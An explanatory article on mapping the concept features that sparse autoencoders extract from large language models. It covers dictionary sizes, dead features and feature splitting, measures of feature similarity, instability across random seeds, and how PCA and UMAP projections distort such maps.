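# Visualising and exploring the concept features of large neural networks at scale

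## Why a model's features are too many to read one by one

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text by computing with long lists of unlabelled numbers. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. One of its main methods breaks a network's internal activity down into features, which are directions in that activity that are active on some inputs but inactive on most. Many features match a concept that a person can name, such as "plant" or "algebra". Researchers can now extract thousands to millions of features from one model. That is too many to read one by one, so researchers also build maps, graphs and search tools to explore them.

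### Activations, layers and neurons

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a second block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each token's vector separately. Each block adds its result to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and the numbers in it at a given layer and token are called activations. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a release of features for Google's Gemma 2 models, describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones. That makes it a natural place to look for features.

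Most neurons, the single units of a network, do not correspond to one feature each, although Google DeepMind (2024) recalls that early interpretability researchers hoped they would. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

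The usual explanation is superposition. A 4,000-dimensional space can hold only 4,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles, and a network can use each of these for a different feature. The features then interfere slightly, which does little harm as long as few are active at once. Each neuron therefore helps represent many features.

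Superposition is still a hypothesis, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) presents it as one. It may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues consider a toy network with one on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the network predicts that token correctly but has to guess among three tokens for the other inputs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two kinds, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two kinds of input, even without superposition. Because of this result and failed attempts to train models whose neurons each respond to one thing, the group decided to leave the model as it is and take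 its activations apart afterwards.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It turns an activation x into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from z:

`z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)`

`x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec`

Here W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The function f does the zeroing. Early SAEs used ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, along with a training penalty on the total activation. TopK keeps the k largest entries and drops the rest. JumpReLU drops any entry below a threshold, with a separate learned threshold for each feature. Lieberum and colleagues train their JumpReLU SAEs to minimise

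`‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀`

which is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the number of non-zero entries in z. An extra active feature is worth having only if it cuts the error by more than λ.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), an open release of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, includes SAEs for Qwen3-8B. In these SAEs, x has 4,096 numbers and z has 65,536, of which TopK keeps 50 or 100. Each entry of z gives the strength of one feature on that token. The matching column of W_dec, a list of 4,096 numbers, is the feature's decoder vector, the direction that the feature adds to the reconstructed activation. If only features 17 and 902 were active, at strengths 3 and 0.5, the reconstruction would be b_dec plus three times feature 17's decoder vector plus half of feature 902's. Without the limit on active features, infinitely many lists of 65,536 numbers would rebuild the same 4,096.

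The whole set of features that one SAE has learned is its dictionary. (Lieberum and colleagues say "latents" for the learned directions and keep "feature" for whatever the model itself represents. Most of the literature is less careful.)

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) tested whether the directions differ from the neurons in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They compared a random subset of features with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of those features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

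The reconstruction is only approximate, though, so every map of a dictionary will omit whatever the dictionary fails to capture. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they ran GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place of the real activation, its predictions dropped to the level expected of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

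### What a researcher has for each feature

Training gives each feature an index number and a decoder vector, but a human reader cannot tell from either what the feature responds to. To find out, researchers run a large body of text through the model and keep the passages that activate the feature most strongly. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20. Almost all of the strongest passages for one feature mention the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature also responds, more weakly, to similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions, so the top examples show only part of its range.

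A language model can then write a short explanation of what the feature responds to. In *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) show a model some passages that activate the feature and some that don't, and ask for an explanation. They then give the model that explanation with a shuffled set of passages and ask it to pick out the ones that activate the feature. Its success rate is the explanation's score, which is useful because explanations can be too broad or wrong.

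A single-feature page puts this material on one screen. Bricken and colleagues published such pages for every feature in 90 dictionaries. Each page shows the activating examples and the next tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. The examples are usually highlighted. A picture in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the announcement of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, highlights phrases such as "Nigerian Prince" and "spot a scam" in shades of blue according to how active a feature for online scams is on them.

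Public websites now host these pages for open models. On Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-12B* page, a visitor can look up a feature by its number, search the explanations, browse a list with previews, or enter text to see which features it activates. Neuronpedia's *qwen3.5-9b* page also has a button that opens a random feature. These tools work well for someone with one feature or phrase in mind.

### Dead features and feature splitting

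The advertised size of a dictionary can be misleading because some of its features never activate. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and found that roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of the features were dead, respectively. The largest dictionary therefore had about 12 million live features.

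Dead features turned out to be a training fault that others could largely fix. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead features without countermeasures. They then started the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and added a training term that pushes dead features to account for the remaining error. Only 7% of the features in their 16-million-feature dictionary were dead. Almost all of the SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* have a negligible number of dead features. Fixing the fault leaves more features to read. Gao and colleagues' dictionary has about 15 million live ones, more than Anthropic's dictionary of twice the size.

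A dictionary's size also affects which features it contains. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their 1-million-feature dictionary. It split into two features in the 4-million dictionary and eleven more specific ones in the 34-million dictionary, a pattern they call feature splitting. Larger dictionaries also contain new features. For example, the two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake features near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, while the smallest has no corresponding features in that neighbourhood.

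*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that a core of features found in small dictionaries will persist in every larger one, and that a large enough dictionary will hold both broad parent features and their narrower children. If this is right, a small dictionary is a fair sample of the most common features, and a researcher could study those without reading a large one. A small dictionary is a poor guide to rare features, however, and McDougall and colleagues still list feature splitting among the open problems.

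There is also no sign that the number of features levels off as dictionaries grow. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it occurred in the training text. They estimated that a dictionary would need around a billion live features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

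### How large the collections have become

The Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries, both from 2024, each cover a single layer. Later releases have mostly grown by covering more layers and more models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. That figure is not comparable with 34 million features in one layer, because it is a sum over all layers and the features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that approximates what the MLP blocks compute.

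| Source | Model and coverage | Number of features |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, one layer | 34 million, about 12 million live |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, one layer | 16 million, about 15 million live |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2, every layer of two models and some layers of a third | over 30 million in total |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, all layers | up to 30 million in total |
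| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, every layer of five models | up to 256,000 per dictionary at every layer, 1 million at four layers of each model |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen models, every layer | 32,000 to 128,000 per dictionary |

Google DeepMind believes, based on its own knowledge of the field, that Gemma Scope 2 is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. It cites more than a trillion trained parameters, but that count is a poor guide to how many features there are to read. No 2025 or 2026 release in the table has a single dictionary as wide as the one from May 2024.

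### The reading load

For the smallest Gemma 2 model, Lieberum and colleagues provide a dictionary of 65,536 features on the residual stream of each of 26 layers, or 1,703,936 features in total. A reader who spent 30 seconds on each, enough to glance at the top examples and form a guess, would need about 14,200 hours, or seven years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. The same release has dictionaries of this width for every layer's attention and MLP outputs, which would triple the time. At the same pace, the 12 million live features from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would take 100,000 hours.

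Machine-written explanations shorten the job, but not enough to make it feasible. Reading 1.7 million one-line explanations at five seconds each would take well over a year of working days, and a person who finished would still not know which features belonged together.

Random sampling can answer questions about averages. Templeton and colleagues drew 100 features and 100 neurons at random and found that the features were easier to interpret. But a random sample of 1,000 features from the Gemma 2 collection has about a 0.06% chance of containing any particular feature. Another shortcut is to read only the features that are active on a chosen text. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) reports hundreds of active features per activation, out of dictionaries of 10,000 to 100,000. That is manageable for one token at one layer, but this approach misses any feature the text doesn't activate.

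### Three tasks for the tools

People mainly want to survey a large feature collection as a whole, find the features for a known concept, and discover things nobody thought to look for.

A researcher surveying a dictionary wants to know what it covers, in what proportions, and where its coverage is sparse. The borough count is a small survey, and it required a prepared list of names and a person to check the explanations. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that exploring millions of features remained an open problem.

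Finding the features for a known concept is the most developed of these tasks. *Qwen-Scope* describes a contrastive method that averages each feature's activation over texts that show the concept and over texts that do not, then selects the features with the largest difference. Researchers can instead search the features' explanations. Both methods require the researcher to know which concept to look for.

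Someone looking for features they don't already know about has no search term to start from. When Templeton and colleagues mapped the features around one for immunology, they found the expected clusters for specific diseases, the immune response and vaccines. They also found a cluster, well away from these, about immunity in the legal and social sense. A search for "legal immunity" might have found those features, but only if somebody had thought to run it. McDougall and colleagues ask whether a model contains families of features that work together in specialised roles, like organs in a body. A list of search terms drawn up in advance would not answer this larger question.

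## How to decide which features are close to each other

Anyone making a map of features has to decide what makes two features close. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) lists four things a researcher could compare: the features' decoder vectors, their activation patterns, their effects on the model's output, and their explanations. Two features can be close on one of these and far apart on another. Maps of whole dictionaries mostly use decoder vectors, co-activation (how often two features are active together) or explanations.

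### Similarity of decoder vectors

The simplest measure is the cosine similarity of two decoder vectors d_i and d_j:

`cos(d_i, d_j) = (d_i · d_j) / (‖d_i‖ ‖d_j‖)`

The cosine similarity between two features' decoder vectors is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A high value means the two features change the reconstructed activation in nearly the same direction. The calculation needs only the SAE's weights, so a researcher can do it without running the model on any text. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, like that of Qwen3-8B, two random directions nearly always have a cosine similarity within 0.05 of zero, so even 0.3 is far above chance.

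Each feature also has an encoder vector, the row of W_enc that helps determine when it is active. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that encoder vectors are a worse guide to whether two features are duplicates, because these vectors depend more on the need to keep features inactive on most inputs than on what the features mean.

Leaving out the encoder loses information, though, because the decoder vector does not determine when a feature is active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how an SAE can learn a decoder vector that points in the right direction for a feature that almost never ranks in the top k. A map of decoder vectors would show that feature in the right place, next to features that are active much more often.

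A high cosine similarity also doesn't mean that one feature influences the other. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in the small model Pythia-160M where a residual-stream feature and an MLP feature together predict a feature in the next residual stream. Removing the MLP feature strongly changed the later feature in 38,125 cases. In 88% of those, neither earlier feature had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the later one. The figure was 54% for Gemma 3 4B, where they tested only the 30,000 top-ranked candidates.

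### Anthropic's neighbourhoods

Templeton and colleagues used decoder similarity to explore Claude 3 Sonnet's features. They picked a feature and looked at the ones closest to it in their three dictionaries. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco, were near the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County were further away. Features for tourist attractions in other parts of the world, such as the Médoc wine region and the Isle of Skye, were further still.

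Topics also change gradually across the medical clusters around the immunology feature. One direction leads from features for weakened immune systems through diseases and immune responses to the organs involved, and another leads from the same features through antibodies to vaccination.

The third neighbourhood, around a feature for inner conflict, has no clean clusters. Features for balancing trade-offs are near those for opposing principles and legal conflict, while features for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt are further away.

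The group concluded from these cases that distance between decoder vectors maps "roughly" onto how related the concepts are. The evidence is a set of examples that people inspected, and the group reports no score for relatedness in these neighbourhoods, no comparison with randomly chosen features and no count of neighbours that don't fit. People are good at finding a connection after the fact. Guilt and trade-offs both seem to belong near inner conflict, but so would many other concepts. The Golden Gate example is more convincing because relatedness there falls with distance in a way that someone could have predicted.

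### Co-activation

Co-activation compares when features are active. A researcher runs a body of text through the model and the SAE, records the strengths h_i and h_j of two features on every token, and computes

`ρ(i, j) = E[h_i h_j] / √(E[h_i²] E[h_j²])`

where E is the average over tokens. This is again a cosine similarity, but of the two features' activation records. It runs from 0, if the features are never active together, to 1, if their strengths are always in the same proportion.

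A simpler approach ignores strength and counts the blocks of text in which each feature is active. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tried five such measures in *The Geometry of Concepts*. To see how they differ, suppose feature A is active in 100 of 10,000 blocks, feature B in 50, and both in 40. The last column gives the scores if A and B were never active in the same block.

| Measure | What it computes | Both in 40 blocks | Never together |
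|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | shared blocks ÷ blocks with either feature | 0.36 | 0 |
| Dice | twice the shared blocks ÷ sum of the two counts | 0.53 | 0 |
| Overlap | shared blocks ÷ the smaller count | 0.80 | 0 |
| Simple matching | share of blocks where both are active or both inactive | 0.993 | 0.985 |
| Phi | correlation between the two on-off records | 0.56 | −0.007 |

Simple matching is nearly useless here because any two rare features are both inactive in almost every block, and this counts as agreement. The overlap coefficient gives high scores to pairs in which a narrow feature is active mostly where a broad one is. If B were active in only one block and A happened to be active there too, their overlap would be 1.

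The length of the block also affects which features count as close. A feature for the word "Golden" and one for the word "Gate" might never be active on the same token, but they would often be active in the same block of 256 tokens, the length Li and colleagues used. Comparing features over long blocks therefore finds those that share a topic, while comparing them on single tokens finds those that respond to the same thing.

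Co-activation also depends on the text. Suvorikova and colleagues compared five dictionaries of a tiny story-writing model, first on stories about animals and then on stories about families. The average mismatch between the dictionaries, measured through co-activation, was 2.6% higher on the family stories, even though the dictionaries were the same. About a third of the difference came from changes in which features were active together, and the rest came from changes in how much each feature was used. The effect is small, and they found no clear difference in three larger models with ten dictionaries for each. Still, someone who maps a dictionary by co-activation should say which text they used. A feature that is never active in that text can't be placed on the map.

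### When the measures disagree

Take a passage of eight tokens in which "bridge" occurs twice, and two features that are active only on that word. Feature A has strengths of 3 and 2 on the two occurrences, and feature B has strengths of 2 and 1. Their co-activation is

`(3×2 + 2×1) / √((3² + 2²)(2² + 1²)) = 8 / √65 ≈ 0.99`

Suppose A's decoder vector is (1, 0) and B's is (0.1, 0.995), so their cosine similarity is only 0.10. A map based on decoder vectors would place the two features far apart, while one based on co-activation would place them almost on top of each other. A map based on explanations would probably also place them close together, because a language model would write both explanations from the same passages.

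Keeping both features could make an SAE's reconstruction more accurate. Together they add (3.2, 1.99) to the activation on the first "bridge" and (2.1, 0.995) on the second. These two vectors point in slightly different directions, so no single feature could rebuild both exactly. If the two features' strengths were always in the same proportion, one feature could replace the pair and leave fewer features active.

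Conversely, a dictionary can contain closely aligned features as long as they are not active on the same input, as *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) points out. Feature splitting can produce such features. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which a broad feature in one dictionary corresponds to several narrow ones in another, which all share its decoder vector and divide its inputs among themselves. The decoder similarity is then 1 for every pair of these features. If eleven narrow features each took an equal share of the broad feature's squared activation, each would have a co-activation of √(1/11), or about 0.30, with the broad feature and 0 with the other narrow ones.

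They also prove that neither decoder similarity nor co-activation limits the other. An SAE that reconstructs its activations perfectly can contain a pair of features with decoder similarity 1 and co-activation 0, or a pair with similarity 0 and co-activation 1. The proof does not establish how often trained SAEs contain such pairs.

Neither measure shows whether two features have the same effect on the model's output. To test this, researchers can remove each feature in turn and compare how the output changes. If the rest of the model were linear, the similarity of these changes would equal the features' co-activation multiplied by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors *after* the later layers have transformed them. Those layers can turn two directions at right angles into the same output, so even A and B might have nearly the same effect.

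### Groups found by co-occurrence

Li and colleagues tested how far co-activation and decoder similarity agree in a dictionary of about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, took up to four 256-token blocks from each, and counted how often features occurred together. They then grouped the features by co-occurrence alone, using spectral clustering, which cuts a network of similarities into a chosen number of groups.

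With two groups of features, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the English group mainly split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. The researchers called these groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain.

They checked in two ways whether the lobes also occupy separate regions of decoder space. First, they clustered the features again, this time by decoder similarity, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. Second, they trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder vector. The results were 954 and 74 standard deviations above random controls, respectively. The phi coefficient gave the best agreement of the five measures.

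Those figures rule out chance but do not measure the strength of the link, because with 16,000 features even a modest link would be many standard deviations from random. The lobes are very coarse, and the paper claims the link only "at coarse enough scale". The evidence is weaker for individual features. The closest decoder neighbours co-occur more than random pairs do, but the difference is smaller at layer 0 than at layer 12. No group appears to have published a direct re-test on another model.

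The choice between the two measures can also change the graph. The online post *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* shows a graph of GPT-2 features built from correlations over a corpus. Its companion notebook, linked in a comment, uses decoder vectors instead, and according to the comment the results look a little different.

### Similarity of explanations

The third measure compares the explanations that a language model has written for each feature. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector e that encodes its meaning, and the similarity of features i and j is `cos(e_i, e_j)`. This requires both models and passages that activate each feature. A reader can see why two features are close by reading their explanations. The measure can also compare features from different layers or models, whose decoder vectors belong to different spaces.

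Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, built a map this way for 36,864 features of the small model SmolLM2. They gave GPT5-mini the 16 contexts that activated each feature most strongly, with the activating token inside double angle brackets, and told it to begin its answer with "This neuron captures...".

The map therefore depends on how GPT5-mini describes the features as well as on the features themselves. Several explanations describe the brackets. One mentions tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup", and another says the verb "click" is often highlighted inside such brackets. One subcluster on the map is about placeholder markers of exactly this form. Some of the brackets may have been in the original text, but they more likely came from the prompt. If so, part of the map groups otherwise unrelated features because GPT5-mini described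 the researchers' highlighting as if it were part of the text.

Stock phrases can have a similar effect. One feature responds to file extensions such as "yml", the M in "M.V.P.", and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". GPT5-mini summed these up as "short, standalone identifier-like tokens", and the feature ended up in a group labelled "Programming, glyphs, and emojis". Many other explanations in that group also describe short tokens that serve as labels. An embedding model can only work with the text it receives, so it will tend to put vague explanations with the same wording close together, however different the features are. (The compulsory opening is less of a problem. All the explanations share it, so it would raise every similarity rather than favour particular pairs.)

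Comparing features by their explanations can also separate features that belong together. In the same comment about the GPT-2 notebook, the writer reports a large group of features that respond to the previous token. These features cluster together by decoder vector, but their machine-written explanations are mostly wrong. A map based on those explanations would probably scatter the group according to the words that happened to appear in the examples.

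Activating passages also don't show the describing model what a feature does to the output. Researchers can drop the explanations with the worst scores, but a correct explanation can still be too vague to place a feature well.

### Dictionaries from different random seeds

All three measures compare features in a fixed dictionary, but which features an SAE learns depends partly on the random seed that sets its initial weights.

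Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different random seeds. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a unique counterpart in the other to maximise the average cosine similarity, once for the decoder vectors and once for the encoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the 32,000 features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, 30% were shared.

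Adding more seeds increased the share of features with a counterpart only slowly. With nine dictionaries of the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so they can't all be dismissed as noise.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses. On this view, a map shows one dictionary rather than the model. A map from a second training run would have many of the same features but also many new ones, which might fill areas that were blank on the first map. These differences may not show up in public collections. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope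 started from the same seed.

The share of features that reappear when an SAE is trained from a different seed depends heavily on the type of SAE. Earlier studies of ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries found that over 90% of features were shared between seeds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. On average, about 75% did. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

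| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The 75% shows that the typical feature recurs in this setting. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%, where it levelled off. The 75% does not correct the earlier 42% and 30%, because the models and dictionary sizes differ and Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match.

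Gerasimov and colleagues' first reply to the objection is that unstable features matter little individually. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable features. Removing a set of unstable features harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a set of stable features a quarter as large. Unstable features also tend to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" occurs in 39% of their explanations but only 11% of those for stable features. A map based on explanations would therefore tend to group many of the least reproducible features in the same regions.

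The second reply is that different seeds divide up the same space in different ways, just as two people could choose different axes to describe the same plane. To test whether this could explain unstable features, the group built artificial data with 80 independent features and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 reliably, but the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) offers a related picture, in which many local features each cover part of a continuous concept, much as place cells in a rat's brain each cover part of a room's floor. The boundaries between these parts could easily differ between runs.

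In GPT-2, the unstable features of one dictionary occupy much the same region as those of another. That region covers about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for stable features. This is still a very large space, so the overlap supports trust in the broad regions of a map more than in its individual points. The group also accepts that its results don't prove every unstable feature arises this way.

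A control experiment gives a better reason to think that the stable features reflect the model. When the group trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, the share of stable features collapsed, yet explanations of the random model's features could still get high scores. Checking whether features recur across seeds can therefore help detect when SAE features don't reflect anything the model has learned, even if their explanations are readable.

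Even features matched between seeds may correspond only partly. In one pair of dictionaries that Suvorikova and colleagues compared, two features both respond to "mom", "dad" and "my". Their method assigns nearly 99% of the first feature's activity to the second, but this accounts for only 55% of the second feature's activity. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes that studies report both how many matched pairs reach a high decoder similarity and how many also have the same effect on the output.

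One remedy is to combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. A map of it would depend much less on a single seed. However, some of its features drifted towards less reproducible directions during the extra training, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

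## Projecting features onto a plane

Once a researcher has chosen a measure of closeness, each feature becomes a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. To draw a map, the researcher needs a projection, which gives every point a position on a plane. No projection can preserve all the distances, so each method preserves some relations and distorts others. Researchers usually project features with UMAP, which is designed to keep each feature's nearest neighbours close. Principal component analysis (PCA) is older and simpler, and its errors are easier to predict.

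### Principal component analysis

PCA finds the plane along which the points spread out most. Applied to decoder vectors, it subtracts the average vector d̄ from each one and finds the direction u₁ in which the results vary most. It then finds the direction u₂, at right angles to u₁, that captures the most of the remaining variation. Feature i goes at the position

`(u₁ · (d_i − d̄), u₂ · (d_i − d̄))`

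Projecting features with PCA can shrink the distances between them but never increase them. Two features that are far apart on a PCA map are therefore at least that far apart in the original space, but features that are close on the map may still differ a great deal in the directions that PCA left out.

PCA may discard nearly all the variance in a set of decoder vectors. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions. If a dictionary's features were spread evenly over all of them, the best plane would keep 2/2,304 of the variance, or less than 0.1%. Two decoder vectors of length 1 at right angles are 1.41 apart, but on this plane they would typically be about 0.04 apart. Real features are not spread perfectly evenly, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features cover about 80% of GPT-2's available dimensions, which suggests that two dimensions will rarely be enough.

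### How UMAP works

UMAP links each point to its neighbours in the original space, then arranges the points on a plane so that linked points end up close together. *UMAP* (2018), which introduced the method, presents it as a general tool for reducing data to any number of dimensions.

It starts by finding each feature's k nearest neighbours. The user sets k, which the software calls `n_neighbors`, and chooses the measure of distance, such as 1 minus the cosine similarity. UMAP then gives the link from feature i to its neighbour j a weight:

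`w(i→j) = exp(−max(0, d(i,j) − ρ_i) / σ_i)`

Here ρ_i is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, and UMAP adjusts σ_i until the k weights add up to log₂ k. Suppose k is 4 and a feature's neighbours are at distances of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The weights must add up to 2, so σ is about 0.164 and the weights are 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. A feature with neighbours at 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08 gets a σ ten times smaller and exactly the same weights, so the later steps of UMAP don't take into account that its neighbours were ten times closer.

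UMAP always gives a feature's nearest neighbour a weight of 1, however far away it is. Even if a feature resembles nothing else in the dictionary, UMAP still links it at full strength to the feature closest to it.

This rescaling follows from the assumptions behind UMAP. The documentation of umap-learn, the original software, lists three: the points are uniformly distributed on a curved surface (a Riemannian manifold), the way of measuring distance is roughly constant within each small region, and the surface is locally connected. If the points are evenly spread, a region that looks sparse must be one where distances are measured on the wrong scale, so it makes sense to rescale them. Decoder vectors probably break the uniformity assumption. Bricken and colleagues concluded from their own dictionaries that related features form denser groups.

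Feature i may count j among its nearest neighbours when j does not count i. UMAP merges the two one-way weights into a single link:

`v = w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂`

*Probabilistic Foundations of Fuzzy Simplicial Sets for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (Keck, Barth and colleagues, 2025) shows that the weights can be read as probabilities. If w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities that two independent links exist, v is the probability that at least one does. Weights of 0.54 and 0.30 give v = 0.68, while weights of 0.54 and 0 give v = 0.54, so a link in one direction is enough to connect two features.

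The next stage is the layout. UMAP measures the similarity of two dots at distance r on the plane as

`q = 1 / (1 + a r^(2b))`

It picks a and b so that this curve stays near 1 up to a distance the user sets, called `min_dist`, and then falls off roughly exponentially. In the default settings a is 1.58 and b is 0.89, which gives a similarity of 0.97 at a distance of 0.1, 0.39 at 1 and 0.16 at 2. UMAP then moves the dots to reduce the sum, over all pairs, of

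`−v log q − (1 − v) log(1 − q)`

Minimising the first term pulls strongly linked dots together, and minimising the second pushes unlinked dots apart. Calculating the repulsion for every pair would take too long, so UMAP goes through the links, pulls the two ends of each one together, and pushes one end away from a few random dots. The steps shrink to zero over the run.

A small `n_neighbors` emphasises small, tight groups, while a large one links each feature to more distant features and emphasises broad regions. `min_dist` affects how tightly the dots pack without changing the neighbour graph. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) set it to 1.0, far above the default, to reduce overlap between dots and make the overall arrangement stand out more than the local clusters.

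t-SNE, the leading method before UMAP, also works by attraction and repulsion. It gives every pair of points a weight instead of keeping only the links between near neighbours, and it scales the weights so that they form a probability distribution, both in the original space and on the plane. A setting called perplexity takes the place of `n_neighbors`. As Islam and Fleischer (2025), in *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP*, point out, the two methods grew out of the same framework but produce drastically different pictures.

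### Anthropic's maps of 2023

Bricken and colleagues projected two dictionaries, one of 4,096 features and one of 512, onto a single map. Both came from the MLP layer of the same one-layer model, so all the decoder vectors had 512 entries and could share a space. They used cosine distance, 15 neighbours and a `min_dist` of 0.05. A second map added a dictionary of 16,384 features, for a total of 20,992, and used a `min_dist` of 0.01.

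The maps show what happens to a feature as dictionaries grow. For base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, the smallest dictionary has one feature, the middle one has three, and the largest has many more. On the second map these features form a tight cluster, as do the features for Arabic script.

To find clusters, the group ran UMAP again on the features of the two smaller dictionaries, reducing them to ten dimensions, and applied a clustering program called HDBSCAN to the result. Clustering in ten dimensions rather than on the flat map is sensible, because ten dimensions leave much more room to keep groups apart. The group also ran a one-dimensional UMAP to order the features in the list that accompanies the map.

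They took the clusters as confirmation that similar features have small angles between their decoder vectors. The map alone can't establish this, because UMAP links each feature at full strength to its nearest neighbour, whatever the angle between them. A tight cluster therefore shows that its members are closer to each other than to other features, but not how close they are. A few cosine similarities would have shown whether the angles were small. The group had also already found the base64 features by reading them, so they didn't discover that cluster on the map.

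### Why every flat map distorts

On a plane, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another, as the corners of an equilateral triangle are. In three-dimensional space, four can. In general, the maximum in n dimensions is n + 1, so in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, it is 2,305.

A square is the best layout on a plane for four points that are all equally far apart. If its sides are 1, its diagonals are √2, or about 1.41, so some distances on the map are 41% longer than others that should be equal. No other layout does better. If the four points form a quadrilateral with no dents, at least one corner has an angle of 90° or more, and the diagonal opposite it is at least √2 times as long as the shorter side meeting there. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, two of the lines from it to the triangle's corners meet at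 120° or more, and the longest distance is at least √3 times the shortest.

The error grows with the number of points. Suppose all 2,305 points lie on a plane, with the closest pair 1 apart, and each is the centre of a circle of diameter 1. The circles don't overlap, so they cover an area of 2,305 × π/4. If the furthest pair of points is D apart, the circles together span at most D + 1, and no shape of that span has a larger area than a circle, π(D + 1)²/4. So (D + 1)² is at least 2,305, and D is at least 47. The furthest pair of features is therefore at least 47 times as far apart as the closest pair, although the two distances were the same in the original space.

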